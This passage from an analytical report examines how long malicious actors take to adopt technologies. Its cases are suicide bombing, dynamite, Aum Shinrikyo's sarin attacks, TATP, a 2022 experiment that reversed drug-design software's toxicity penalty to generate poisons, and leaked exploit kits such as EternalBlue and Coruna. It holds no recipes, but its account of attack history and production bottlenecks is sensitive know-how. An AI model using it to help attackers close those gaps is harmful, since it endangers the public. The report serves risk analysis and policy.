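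Religious groups had an estimated 50–60% chance of adoption in their first five years, 27% at 15 years and 15% at 22. Among groups without a religious motive, the chance was never more than 7.5% for young groups, and age made no significant difference. Groups with links to al-Qaeda were more likely to adopt. Religion may matter partly because it connects groups that can teach one another. After Israel deported 415 Palestinians, mostly Hamas members, to Lebanon in 1992, Hamas and Hezbollah apparently began to train together.

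Hezbollah, Hamas, al-Qaeda and the Tamil Tigers all used suicide attacks. The Tigers, a non-religious group in Sri Lanka, carried out 191 between 1981 and 2003, almost as many as all the groups in the Middle East combined. The Provisional IRA and ETA never used suicide attacks. Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction, started only about two decades after Hezbollah, although it could have afforded the materials all along.

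The age result is weaker than it looks because Horowitz measured every group's age in 2006, not when it adopted the tactic or broke up. A group that formed in 1969 and disbanded in 1980 would count as a 37-year-old that failed to adopt, even though it never had the chance to copy Hezbollah. Horowitz partly addresses this by listing the adopters' ages when they first used the tactic, which shows that even early adopters tended to be young.

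A group that doesn't adopt suicide bombing may still be capable of it. The IRA judged its operations partly by whether its own members survived, and it may have feared that civilian deaths would reduce its public support. Horowitz accepts that public support could have mattered, but notes that the Tigers depended on their population about as much as the IRA did, or even less, and still adopted the tactic. Nearly every group that took up suicide bombing, however, had a direct or indirect link to an earlier adopter, which suggests that groups don't simply work it out independently once they have the money.

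AI could shorten such lags if it can do some of a teacher's work. Breaking Defense cites a study that found the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used AI for purposes including "weapons troubleshooting", and notes that incompetence and poor logistics are major causes of failed attacks. CSIS expects AI to make weaker attackers modestly more competent, but not to replace trust, financing and practical experience. Horowitz's evidence supports that caution where the main obstacle is reorganising a group, but is less reassuring where it is a technical problem that an expert could diagnose from a description.

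### From early failures to mastery

Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones (2019) warn in *Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* that terrorists' early failures with a technology can be misleading. They describe four phases of adoption. In the first, a group's attempts mostly disappoint. In the second, companies improve the product for ordinary customers, which also helps the group. In the third, the group's success rate jumps. In the fourth, governments and companies develop countermeasures, and each side tries to stay ahead of the other. The second phase complicates the idea that legitimate progress gives warning, because the companies making that progress also do much of the attackers' development work for them.

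*Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020) uses drones and social media as examples. It traces terrorists' use of social media from Anwar al-Awlaki, an al-Qaeda preacher who died in 2011. His YouTube sermons inspired numerous plots, but he mostly didn't coordinate with the attackers. Islamic State later assigned members to guide recruits online, from choosing a target to carrying out the attack. Junaid Hussain, the first of these "virtual plotters" to become widely known, often contacted recruits through Twitter, and the authorities arrested almost all of them. Later plotters made more use of encrypted apps. In March 2016, after coordinating with a planner in Raqqa, a team of suicide bombers killed more than 30 people in Brussels. Social media companies did not step up their efforts to remove Islamic State's material until that year.

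The same article interprets a 2019 attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany, as an early step on the curve. The gunman's homemade weapons, built partly with 3D-printed components, jammed three times. The technology has since improved. According to an article from the British research centre CREST, the authorities later charged three men with planning an attack on an Islamic education centre in Leeds, and found a 3D-printed semi-automatic firearm.

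Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues don't claim that every group follows the curve. Both of their main cases are technologies that terrorists eventually mastered, so they can't show how often groups give up after failing at first. But they do identify attackers' failed attempts as another source of warning. The experts at the 2010 workshop also thought such failures deserve attention, though they were pessimistic about prediction. In five of their seven cases, they thought intelligence or police work could have given some warning, but the warning's significance was clear only in hindsight.

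Most terrorists adopt technology fairly late, but a few are pioneers, according to an article from CREST. In 1984, when fewer than 10% of Americans owned a computer, the Ku Klux Klan leader Louis Beam set up a network of computer bulletin boards to spread white supremacist material. He toured the country with a Commodore 64 to win over sceptical allies. Legitimate users still came first, since Beam hadn't invented the home computer or the bulletin board. But the lag was short, because white supremacists used the network for the same purpose as everyone else used bulletin boards, to exchange messages.

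### Criminals who want money

Terrorists may be a poor guide to what criminals will do. CSIS says terrorist groups often lack technical expertise, discipline and specialised staff, and considers them generally less capable than sophisticated criminal organisations that care only about money. Gary Ackerman, another participant in the 2010 workshop, warned that theories of innovation from other fields may not apply to terrorists, because they don't always pursue a single clear goal such as profit. Business is a closer comparison for criminals who pursue only profit, because a gang can see whether a new fraud makes money and drop it if it doesn't.

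Profit can also pay for the next attempt. The earlier formula for how long an attacker must wait to afford a capability assumed a fixed budget. If the budget B grows by a factor of g each year while the cost C falls by a factor of k, the wait becomes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(kg)

If costs fall 3-fold a year, the syndicate in the earlier example could cut its wait from 4.2 years to about 2.6 by doubling its budget every year. The doubling is only an illustration, and a gang may spend its profits on houses and cars instead. But successful criminals can choose to reinvest their profits, whereas a bombing usually brings in no revenue.

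Specialisation should help too. A gang that can sell its services to other gangs can pay someone to write malicious code full-time, while a small terrorist cell needs the same few people to raise money, find a target and build the weapon. Failure also has much milder consequences in some kinds of crime. A fraudster can send 10,000 emails, see which wording works and try again the next day, whereas a bomb maker may die from the first mistake.

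The distinction isn't absolute. ETA came to finance itself through kidnapping and racketeering, and Mexican drug cartels use drones to move contraband and to carry out attacks. The important factor is whether a capability earns money that the attacker can spend on improving it.

### What this predicts

When a technology requires a factory, scarce materials or an experienced teacher, low-resource attackers should reach it years or decades after states and companies do, if at all. If a terrorist group had made a nerve agent within a few years of its discovery, that would count heavily against this prediction.

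Attackers should adopt finished consumer products after much shorter lags, because the manufacturer has already made them cheap, reliable and easy to use. They should adopt communication tools especially fast, since a terrorist wants the same thing from a messaging app as any other customer. Improvising weapons from consumer products should take longer and involve some failed attempts.

Malicious actors are most likely to reach a capability first when it is a harmful combination of cheap parts that no legitimate company has a reason to put together. Criminals should adopt a technology faster than terrorists wherever it is profitable.

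A capability that is hard to develop can also suddenly become easy to use. A hacking tool might take a team of specialists months to write, but once somebody publishes it, a teenager can run it in minutes.

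## Chemistry: explosives and nerve agents

Chemistry has a much longer record of misuse than AI, so these predictions can be tested over decades. Dynamite was sold as a finished product, while nerve agents had to be made in a laboratory by trained chemists. TATP, another explosive, is harder to classify because neither companies nor armies wanted it. In the newest case, an experiment published in 2022, a drug company's software proposed thousands of poisons.

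### Dynamite

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 and sold it for mining and construction. In 1881, the People's Will, a Russian revolutionary group, used it to kill Tsar Alexander II. Hammes calls this an early use, not the first, so malicious use followed the patent by at most 14 years.

Also in 1881, Irish republicans known as Fenians began a series of bombings in British cities that lasted until 1885. Whelehan (2012), in *The Dynamiters*, calls it the first urban bombing campaign in history.

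The British government had plenty of warning. Parliament regulated the production and sale of dynamite in the Explosives Act of 1875, according to The Conversation. That December, the newspaper *The Irish World* urged Fenians "not only to scare, but to hurt England", according to *The Fenian Dynamite Campaign and the Irish American Impetus for Dynamite Terror*. In 1880, two Fenian leaders, Jeremiah O'Donovan Rossa and Patrick Crowe, openly declared that they would bomb political and economic targets in Britain. But Crowe set up his bomb factory in Peoria, Illinois, according to History Ireland's *Scientific warfare or the quickest way to liberate Ireland*, and the Explosives Act did not apply there.

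Hammes says that dynamite attacks consistently surprised the authorities because government experts hadn't built such weapons and didn't expect anyone else to. That seems too strong for Britain after 1880, when the bombers had announced their plans. It is more plausible as a claim about the weapon itself, since engineers used dynamite to move rock and had no reason to develop a small bomb that one person could carry into a crowd.

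Revolutionaries wanted such a bomb before dynamite existed. Engelsberg Ideas' *Keeping it simple* quotes the German radical Karl Heinzen, who in 1853 called for a missile that one man could throw to kill hundreds. In January 1858, the Italian nationalist Felice Orsini tried to kill Napoleon III in Paris with bombs of his own design. The emperor survived, but the bombs killed eight people and wounded 156. Since the motive already existed, it probably took those 14 years for dynamite to become common and for radicals to learn to use it.

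Governments could still reduce the harm after the first attacks. Hammes credits regulation with reducing dynamite bombings in Europe in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States failed to regulate, and anarchists and unionists carried out 216 bombings between 1867 and 1934. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regulation, because Europe and the United States also differed in their politics and labour disputes.

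### Nerve agents in the hands of states

Nerve agents are poisons that disrupt the signals between nerves and muscles, and they can kill within minutes. Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, was looking for pesticides when he discovered tabun, the first nerve agent to become a weapon. On 23 December 1936, a spilled drop of it constricted his pupils and made it hard for him to breathe. A 1935 government ordinance required the company to report the discovery to the German War Office, according to *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*. Schrader discovered sarin in 1938, and army tests found it ten times as toxic as tabun, according to Oxford University Press (2009).

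Chemists may have made a nerve agent long before they knew what it could do. *Advances in toxicology and medical treatment of chemical warfare nerve agents* dates the first synthesis to 1854, about eighty years before anyone developed nerve agents as weapons. The lag is better measured from 1936, when Schrader noticed their toxicity.

IG Farben was a lawful company doing ordinary pesticide research when it discovered tabun, so a legitimate actor reached nerve agents first. But it had to report the discovery to the German government, so its lead over a hostile state was negligible. Germany later produced about 12,000 tons of tabun, though it never used nerve agents in the Second World War. Allied governments learned the details only at the end of the war.

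Iraq became the first country to use a nerve agent on the battlefield in February 1984, when it attacked Iranian troops at Majnoon Island with tabun, poisoning several thousand people and killing more than 300 within half an hour. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, notes that companies in Western Europe and the United States had supplied key technologies for Iraq's chemical arsenal, and that the Soviet Union and its allies had trained the Iraqi military in chemical warfare. Since Iraq was a hostile state, its attack doesn't count as the first harmful use.

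### Aum Shinrikyo

In 1994, Aum Shinrikyo became the first low-resource attacker to use a nerve agent. The group began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo and developed into an apocalyptic sect under its founder, Shoko Asahara. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces the sect's turn toward mass violence to 1990, when it spent millions of dollars on parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes.

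According to Zanders, Aum first tried to use sarin in March 1994 to kill the leader of a rival religious group, but the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. In June, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, hoping to kill three judges who were about to rule against the sect in a land dispute. The judges survived, but the attack killed eight other people, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, a summary by Japan's Ministry of Justice. In December, Aum killed a man with VX, another nerve agent. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800.

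Aum's first attempt came just over 57 years after Schrader's discovery. That lag fits the prediction for technologies that need a laboratory and skilled staff.

But those 57 years are weak evidence of how long the technical difficulty alone would have delayed attackers. Aum was using sarin about four years after it turned to mass violence. Zanders knew of no other terrorist organisation that had tried to acquire and use military chemical agents on a large scale, and found that terrorists had shown relatively little interest in poisons of any kind. If a sect with similar money, chemists and ambitions had formed in 1960, the lag might have been decades shorter.

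### The warnings that Japan missed

Governments had known about nerve agents for almost half a century when Aum used them, but the Japanese police needed a sign that this particular group was making one. They had several chances to notice. In 1990, they arrested three Aum leaders for fraudulently buying land. Bleek writes that the sect was building chemical weapons facilities on that land without the police knowing.

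A police laboratory identified traces of sarin in Matsumoto six days after the attack. The National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) reports that, about four months later, a leak contaminated the ground outside the building where Aum made sarin, and soil analysis found a breakdown product of the agent. It also reports that investigators established that the sect had bought large amounts of relevant chemicals.

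The police still chose not to confront Aum. Japanese law protected registered religious groups from investigation of their activities or doctrine, and no law prohibited making chemical weapons. Aum also often sued its critics. The police had the evidence four or five months before the Tokyo attack but did not respond in time.

Asahara found out that the police were preparing to raid the sect. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he ordered the Tokyo attack on 18 March 1995, two days before it took place, probably to cause chaos and prevent the raid. The late response to the warning therefore seems to have triggered the worst attack.

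Tokyo's emergency services hadn't learned from Matsumoto either. Paramedics and emergency doctors didn't recognise nerve agent poisoning. A police institute identified sarin within about three hours but didn't tell the hospitals, which learned of it from television. A doctor who had treated victims in Matsumoto recognised the symptoms while watching the news and told hospitals in Tokyo.

### Why a rich sect did less harm than a state

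Aum had far more money than most terrorist groups. One of its leaders put its net worth at about $1.5 billion in March 1995, and it had about 10,000 members in Japan. It recruited chemists with advanced degrees and designed a plant to produce thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. Yet the chemical attacks for which a court convicted Aum's leader, Asahara, killed 22 people, compared with more than 300 killed in half an hour at Majnoon Island. The month after the Tokyo attack, a conventional bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168.

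The planned plant never produced what its designers intended. Aum shut it down after an accident in the summer of 1994, then tried unsuccessfully to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to help restart it. The sect did make multiple kilograms of sarin, which the National Academies considers remarkable for a group without state backing. But the sarin members released in Tokyo was dilute, and they had only two days to prepare the attack.

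Zanders blames much of Aum's poor performance on how it organised the work. It relied on relatively unskilled members to run and maintain its facilities, and chose them partly for their devotion to the sect, which contributed to accidents and leaks. The people who developed the poisons also had to work out how to release them and then carry out the attacks, although they had little experience of planning operations. A state can give each of these jobs to specialists and test its weapons on its own land without fear of a police raid.

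Aum's attempts at biological weapons suggest that practical skill mattered more than money. The same leaders, with the same funds, tried to make botulinum toxin and anthrax before and alongside their chemical work. They released material in and around Tokyo several times, and apparently harmed nobody. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of Aum, attributed the difference to the kind of skill required. He told Global Security Newswire (*Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow written instructions. Aum's chemists could make a working nerve agent, but they didn't know enough to produce and use it as a state could.

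This report counts Aum as a low-resource attacker because it lacked a state's staff and facilities, but it was close to the upper limit of that category. It spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, more than the $1 million budgeted for a crime syndicate's operation on RAND's scale. However, only about a dozen people in its inner circle personally carried out the crimes, far fewer than the hundred specialists in the scale's next tier.

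If Aum was too rich to count as an ordinary terrorist group, the lag for nerve agents had reached almost 90 years by late 2026 and was still growing, since no ordinary group seems to have made one. After the Tokyo attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years, according to a University of Maryland review written about 25 years later. The predicted attack didn't come, though some later groups used cruder chemicals, such as the chlorine that al-Qaeda in Iraq added to vehicle bombs in 2006 and 2007.

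### TATP

Richard Wolffenstein, a German chemist, discovered triacetone triperoxide, or TATP, by accident in Berlin in 1895. DW reports that he patented it, but that it was too dangerous to sell. Military and industrial researchers later investigated explosives of this type and mostly rejected them because they were so unstable.

Palestinians on the West Bank were using TATP by the 1980s, according to International Business Times' *What Is TATP?*. The lag was therefore 85 to 94 years. Terrorists later used it in the failed London bombings of 21 July 2005 and the Paris attacks of November 2015. After the Brussels bombings of March 2016, police found it in a suspect's apartment, according to International Business Times UK's *What is TATP, the 'Mother of Satan' explosive used by terrorists?*. A TATP bomb killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena in May 2017.

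Armies need explosives that soldiers can store for years and carry over rough ground, and mining companies need explosives that workers can handle safely. Both can buy explosives more stable than TATP. Terrorist groups often can't, and someone planning a suicide attack may accept a high risk of dying early. TATP's instability ruled it out for legitimate users but was much less of an obstacle for some attackers.

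Controls on better explosives may have added to TATP's appeal. Governments gradually tightened the export rules for Semtex, a plastic explosive popular with terrorists, and in the 1990s its manufacturer added a chemical marker that made it easier to detect. But TATP came into use on the West Bank before the marker was added, so the marker can't explain why it came into use there.

Someone tracking legitimate progress in explosives would have seen a patent for TATP in 1895 and then very little. No army adopted it, and no company tried to make it cheaper or safer. Many patented compounds are never used, so the patent alone gave no reason to single this one out. The experts' judgement that TATP was too dangerous might even have been reassuring, although they were judging only whether it was useful to people like themselves.

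This exposes a weakness in the formula for warning time. If K is the date when the authorities could have read about TATP, they had about 90 years to prepare. If K is the date when they recognised TATP as a likely terrorist weapon, they may have had no warning, because the attacks were the first clear sign. The second date is more useful, since nobody prepares for every explosive that chemists have rejected.

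By the time terrorists had adopted TATP, watching laboratories was of little use because the instructions were widely available and the ingredients had ordinary uses. Engelsberg Ideas therefore argues that prevention has to focus on restricting access to ingredients and spotting unusual purchases. It adds that automatically monitoring everyone's online shopping would need unprecedented cooperation between companies and the state, and that people would consider it too intrusive.

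### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

In 2020, the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how AI for drug discovery could be misused. The company already had this dual-use capability, but King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) quotes its researchers as later writing that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

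The MegaSyn software proposes new molecules and normally penalises any that it predicts will be toxic. Fabio Urbina and colleagues made it reward toxicity instead. It generated about 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a computer from 2015. They included VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic than VX. The team didn't make or test any of them, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use* (Suuberg, 2022) notes that the team published the experiment in March 2022 but kept the molecules secret.

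The experiment showed that a small company could repurpose a drug-design tool to search for poisons quickly and cheaply. The software also proposed known nerve agents that were missing from its training data, so it was doing more than guessing at random. But these few matches don't show how many of the other molecules would be as toxic as predicted, or whether anyone could make them. Under the rule for dating cases, a computed list doesn't count as a first demonstration, so there is no date yet from which to measure the lag.

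Rosenzweig (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Chemical and Biological Weapons*, was more alarmed. He conceded that making the molecules isn't trivial, but saw no reason why it should be less feasible for poisons than for drugs. But drug candidates often fail at that stage because, as von Csefalvay (2022) points out in *A different shade of grey*, chemists have never found a practical way to produce many promising drugs in quantity. He adds that a weapon must meet further requirements that toxicity models don't assess, and that attackers have little need for anything deadlier than VX.

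Aum's record supports the sceptics. Its chemists already knew which molecules they wanted but had trouble producing them in quantity and using them. A longer list of poisons would not have solved those problems. A new molecule could be more useful to an attacker if it avoided international controls or escaped detection, but von Csefalvay argues that models of this kind don't help with either.

The researchers wanted controls on access to such software, a hotline for reporting misuse and better ethical training for scientists. They also worried that commercial laboratories might make a toxic molecule for a customer without proper checks. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology would readily help anyone develop a weapon. Von Csefalvay went further, arguing that controls would hinder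 research without stopping a determined attacker. Checks by the laboratories seem easier to justify than limits on software, because they apply to production, where Aum struggled.

The disclosure worked well. The team briefed the White House science office and published a follow-up comment, *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), that July. International institutions moved more slowly. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, held a conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024 and started a working group in January 2025 (OPCW, 2025). The group's questions included the risks and indicators of misuse, and its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), came out in March 2026, four years after the experiment became public. The blogger osint4cbrne complains in *Mind the Chemical Gap* that safety tests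 of frontier AI models still mostly overlook chemical weapons.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public case of an attacker making a weapon from an AI-designed molecule, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### What set the lag

| Case | First demonstration | First harmful use | Lag | Warning | Main cause of the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 1867 | 1881 or earlier | At most 14 years | Public product; Fenians announced their campaign in 1880 | Supply and familiarity |
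| Nerve agents | 1936 | 1994 | 57 years | Police had strong evidence against Aum by late 1994 | Motive and production skill |
| TATP | 1895 | 1980s | 85 to 94 years | Public patent, but no clear sign of the threat | Motive |
| AI-designed poisons | None, only computation | None known | Not started | Published in 2022 | Production skill and little need for new poisons |

Lack of knowledge explains little of the delay before attackers used the two explosives, since both inventors patented them. It mattered more for nerve agents. Germany kept them secret from its enemies for about eight years, and after the war governments carried out the final stages of production in facilities they controlled. Access to materials mattered for dynamite, which became easier for attackers to use as factories spread.

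A lack of production skill limited the harm Aum Shinrikyo did and kept most other groups from trying. But motive probably had the largest effect on when terrorists first used each weapon. They didn't use TATP until some were willing to tolerate its faults, and they didn't use nerve agents until a group had both chemists and a wish to kill strangers in large numbers.

A lag that exists because malicious actors lack a motive can end abruptly. By 1989, nerve agents had existed for more than fifty years without being used in a terrorist attack, and an observer might reasonably have expected many more years without one. Aum turned to mass violence in 1990 and was using sarin by 1994.

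## Hacking tools that leaked from governments to criminals

Terrorists went decades without wanting nerve agents, whereas criminals have always had a reason to break into computers. Most criminals lack the skill and money to build the best hacking tools, but they don't need either if they get tools that someone else built.

These tools are exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into or take over a system. The most valuable ones use zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Governments spend heavily on exploits and keep them secret. By the time two sets of these tools leaked, their builders had probably been ahead of everyone else for years, but hardly any of that time benefited the public.

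### EternalBlue

Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026) recounts how the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, and then lost it to thieves. The NSA had reportedly used it for more than five years before telling Microsoft about the flaw. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using it to spread between computers, locking people's files and demanding a ransom.

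The patch came 59 days before the WannaCry attack. But Microsoft did not tell its customers that the NSA had a working exploit, so those who waited for clearer evidence of the danger had only the 28 days between the leak and the attack to install the patch. If reports that the NSA used EternalBlue for five years are right, the 59 days were at most about 3% of the time between the agency's first use of it and WannaCry.

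Two months was too short for many organisations to install the patch. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) notes that users and organisations often put off installing patches for months or longer. A hospital or factory may want to test a patch first, in case it stops important equipment from working. Other computers had no patch to install because they ran software that the vendor no longer maintained. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), calls flaws in such software "immortal". Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows XP in 2014, and released a patch for the general public only after WannaCry had struck.

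WannaCry looked like ordinary criminal extortion, but Nextgov attributes it to North Korea. Nextgov also links Russia to NotPetya, another destructive attack that used EternalBlue. Both attackers were hostile states, so neither attack counts as the first harmful use. After 14 April, though, a gang without a state's resources could download EternalBlue for free.

### Coruna

Coruna is a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that combine into five complete ways of taking over a phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes three successive users. In February 2025, Google caught a customer of a company that sells spying tools using parts of the kit. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid it on Ukrainian websites and attacked selected iPhone users from one area. At the end of the year, Google found it on many fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. A profit-seeking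 group operating from China was using it to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited on a vulnerable iPhone.

About ten months passed between Google's first sighting of the kit, in February 2025, and the criminal campaign. The actual lag was longer, because the kit already existed when Google saw it. *Coruna*, an analysis by the Russian security company Kaspersky, found that the code checks whether a phone runs iOS 17.2, a version of the iPhone software from December 2023. Kaspersky assumes that this was the latest version when the developers built the kit. If so, the lag for the kit as a whole was about two years.

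Parts of Coruna are older still. One exploit is an updated version of one that Kaspersky discovered in 2023 in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign against iPhones. Others work only on iOS 13, which Apple released in 2019. If the developers wrote those when iOS 13 was new, the lag for that part of the kit was about six years, but they may have written them later to attack old phones.

The amount of warning also depends on what people needed to know. Apple patched one of the most important flaws in January 2024, almost two years before the criminal campaign, and SecurityWeek's *Nation-State iOS Exploit Kit ‘Coruna’ Found Powering Global Attacks* says that iOS 17.3, released that month, is enough to stop the kit. An iPhone owner who installed updates promptly was safe from Coruna without having heard of it. But anyone who needed to know about the kit itself had to wait until Google published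 its findings in March 2026, two or three months after the criminals had started. Google didn't have the complete kit until the end of 2025. Before publishing, it privately helped Ukraine's cyber security agency clean up the infected websites.

The criminals probably couldn't have built Coruna themselves. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Rocky Cole, a co-founder of the mobile security company iVerify, told WIRED that it had cost millions of dollars to develop. That is more than the $1 million RAND's scale allows for a crime syndicate's operation. At least once, the gang carelessly put a debug version of the kit online with the developers' internal names still readable, which is how Google Threat Intelligence Group learned the kit's name. The exploits came with detailed notes in native English, while the part that stole cryptocurrency had messages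 in Chinese and some comments that AI may have written. This suggests that the gang got the expensive exploits ready-made and had to add only the cheaper code for stealing cryptocurrency.

Nobody has proved who built Coruna, and Google's report doesn't name a developer. Cole thinks the US government is the most likely source, but told reporters that this was "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet", according to Nextgov. TechCrunch reported that two former employees of L3Harris, an American defence contractor, said the company's Trenchant division had built at least part of Coruna, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence with surveillance tools*. Kaspersky (2026) is confident that the same author wrote central parts of Coruna and of the tools used in Operation Triangulation, which Russian officials blamed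 on the NSA.

How Coruna spread is also unclear, though Google suspects that there is an active market in second-hand exploits. Peter Williams, a former Trenchant employee, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to selling at least eight of its exploits to a Russian broker, but that doesn't establish that Coruna was among them. Coruna also doesn't seem to be the only such kit. Two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google Threat Intelligence Group published another on DarkSword, a set of iPhone exploits that several groups had adopted.

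If an American contractor built Coruna for its own government, a legitimate actor had the tool at least two years before malicious ones did. If a hostile state's contractor built it, the case isn't evidence of whether legitimate actors lead, but criminals still got an expensive tool without paying to develop it.

### Who exploited zero-days in 2025

Beyond these two leaks, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Google could identify the attackers in fewer than half of the 90 cases. The table uses the breakdown in SecurityWeek's article about the count, *Google*, and includes attributions Google considered only likely.

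| Who exploited the flaw | Zero-days | Share of those attributed |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% |
| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 21% |
| Unknown | 48 | – |

For the first time since Google began counting, surveillance vendors exploited more zero-days than state espionage groups did. The vendors' customers need only enough money to buy access. Charrier and colleagues think the vendors are giving a wider range of attackers access to zero-days than ever before. China remained the most active state, and groups linked to it exploited at least ten zero-days.

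Criminals exploited nine zero-days in 2025, up from five in 2024 and close to the ten in 2023. In one case, extortionists claiming links to the CL0P brand broke into companies' Oracle business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before Oracle released a patch, and may have started a month earlier. They then emailed executives to say they had stolen the companies' data. Even if a government had known about the flaw for years, that would not have helped Oracle's customers.

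Because 48 of the 90 zero-days are unattributed, the share exploited by criminals could be anywhere from 10%, if they exploited none of the 48, to 63%, if they exploited all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the true share may not be close to the 21% found among attributed cases, because extortionists, who have to contact their victims, are easier to identify than spies, who try to go unnoticed.

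The count also leaves out zero-days whose use nobody detected or disclosed. Google thinks attackers are getting better at hiding, and that it misses many attacks on routers and security appliances, which usually can't run the software that detects intruders. Counting flaws rather than attacks raises the total for surveillance vendors, because they specialise in phones and breaking into a phone may take three or more zero-days. The categories also overlap. Several groups exploited one flaw in the same period in July 2025, possibly including a Russian group that does both espionage and crime for profit.

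### How often two parties find the same flaw

An exploit that never leaks can still lose its value if somebody else finds the same flaw. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other in 2014. If this happened to most flaws, others would soon discover any flaw a government kept secret. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often it happens and got rather different answers.

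Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group that they call BUSBY. Some of its staff had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. In the median year, other people found and made public the flaws behind 5.76% of the exploits that were still secret at the start of the year. For 90-day periods the median was 0.87%, and over the full 14 years the share was about 40%.

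Herr and colleagues used public and internal records of serious flaws in four pieces of software. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party reported it independently after the first report, usually before the public learned of it.

| Source | Flaws | Share that someone else found |
|---|---|---|
| BUSBY's exploits | 207 | 5.76% in a year |
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
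| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |
| Last four combined | 2,679 | 12.7% |

The gap is widest over short periods. After three months, second parties had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with less than 1% for BUSBY.

Part of the difference comes from what the studies compared. BUSBY chose flaws that were useful for breaking into computers, and Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found them. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, including a company's own staff and an outsider. Their count probably missed many rediscoveries, because criminals rarely report what they find and researchers have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out. For example, OpenSSL's records don't show that two parties found Heartbleed. But researchers follow one another's work, so some of the rediscoveries may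 not have been independent.

The RAND study's own figures also suggest that 5.76% is too low. Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit stays secret for 6.9 years on average, using a model in which the risk of discovery is the same every year. In that model, the chance that someone finds a given flaw within a year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) = 0.135

or about 13.5%, close to the combined figure from Herr and colleagues. The two RAND estimates use different subsets of the data, since only 127 exploits had good enough dates for the second. The 5.76% is also a median of yearly rates that varied a lot, so it gives little weight to the years in which many exploits became public. Around 13% a year seems a better guess than 6%, though neither study settles it.

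Herr and colleagues also had to correct their own work. Naked Security reported the first version's rediscovery rate as 15% to 20%, but some of the duplicates were automatic reports from Google's testing system or repeat reports from the same person. The October 2017 revision removed them, along with a calculation suggesting that rediscovery of flaws held by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected each year.

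Neither study measures how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps quiet about it, which is what a government most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection to the RAND study. Rival agencies might find the same flaws more often than the public does, because they use similar methods and want to get into similar systems. They might also find them less often, because an agency with a few good ways into a product has little reason to look for more.

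Even a low rate of rediscovery adds up over many flaws and several years. If an agency keeps 50 flaws secret and the rate is 5.76% a year, it should expect other people to find about three of them within a year, and the chance that they find at least one is about 95%. At 13%, it should expect them to find six or seven. For a single flaw kept for five years, the chance of rediscovery is about 26% at the lower rate and 50% at the higher one. These figures assume that the risk is constant and that all flaws are equally easy to find. AI that searches for flaws could raise the rates, and neither study could have accounted for it.

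### When a government keeps a flaw secret

US agencies that know of a software flaw use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the developer or keep the flaw secret for spying. Ablon and Bogart set out the case for keeping it secret. If the software has many flaws, fixing one does little to protect users, because attackers can find another. If flaws are few and hard to find, attackers probably won't find this one. The case against is that there is always some chance an enemy will find it, and the harm could be severe.

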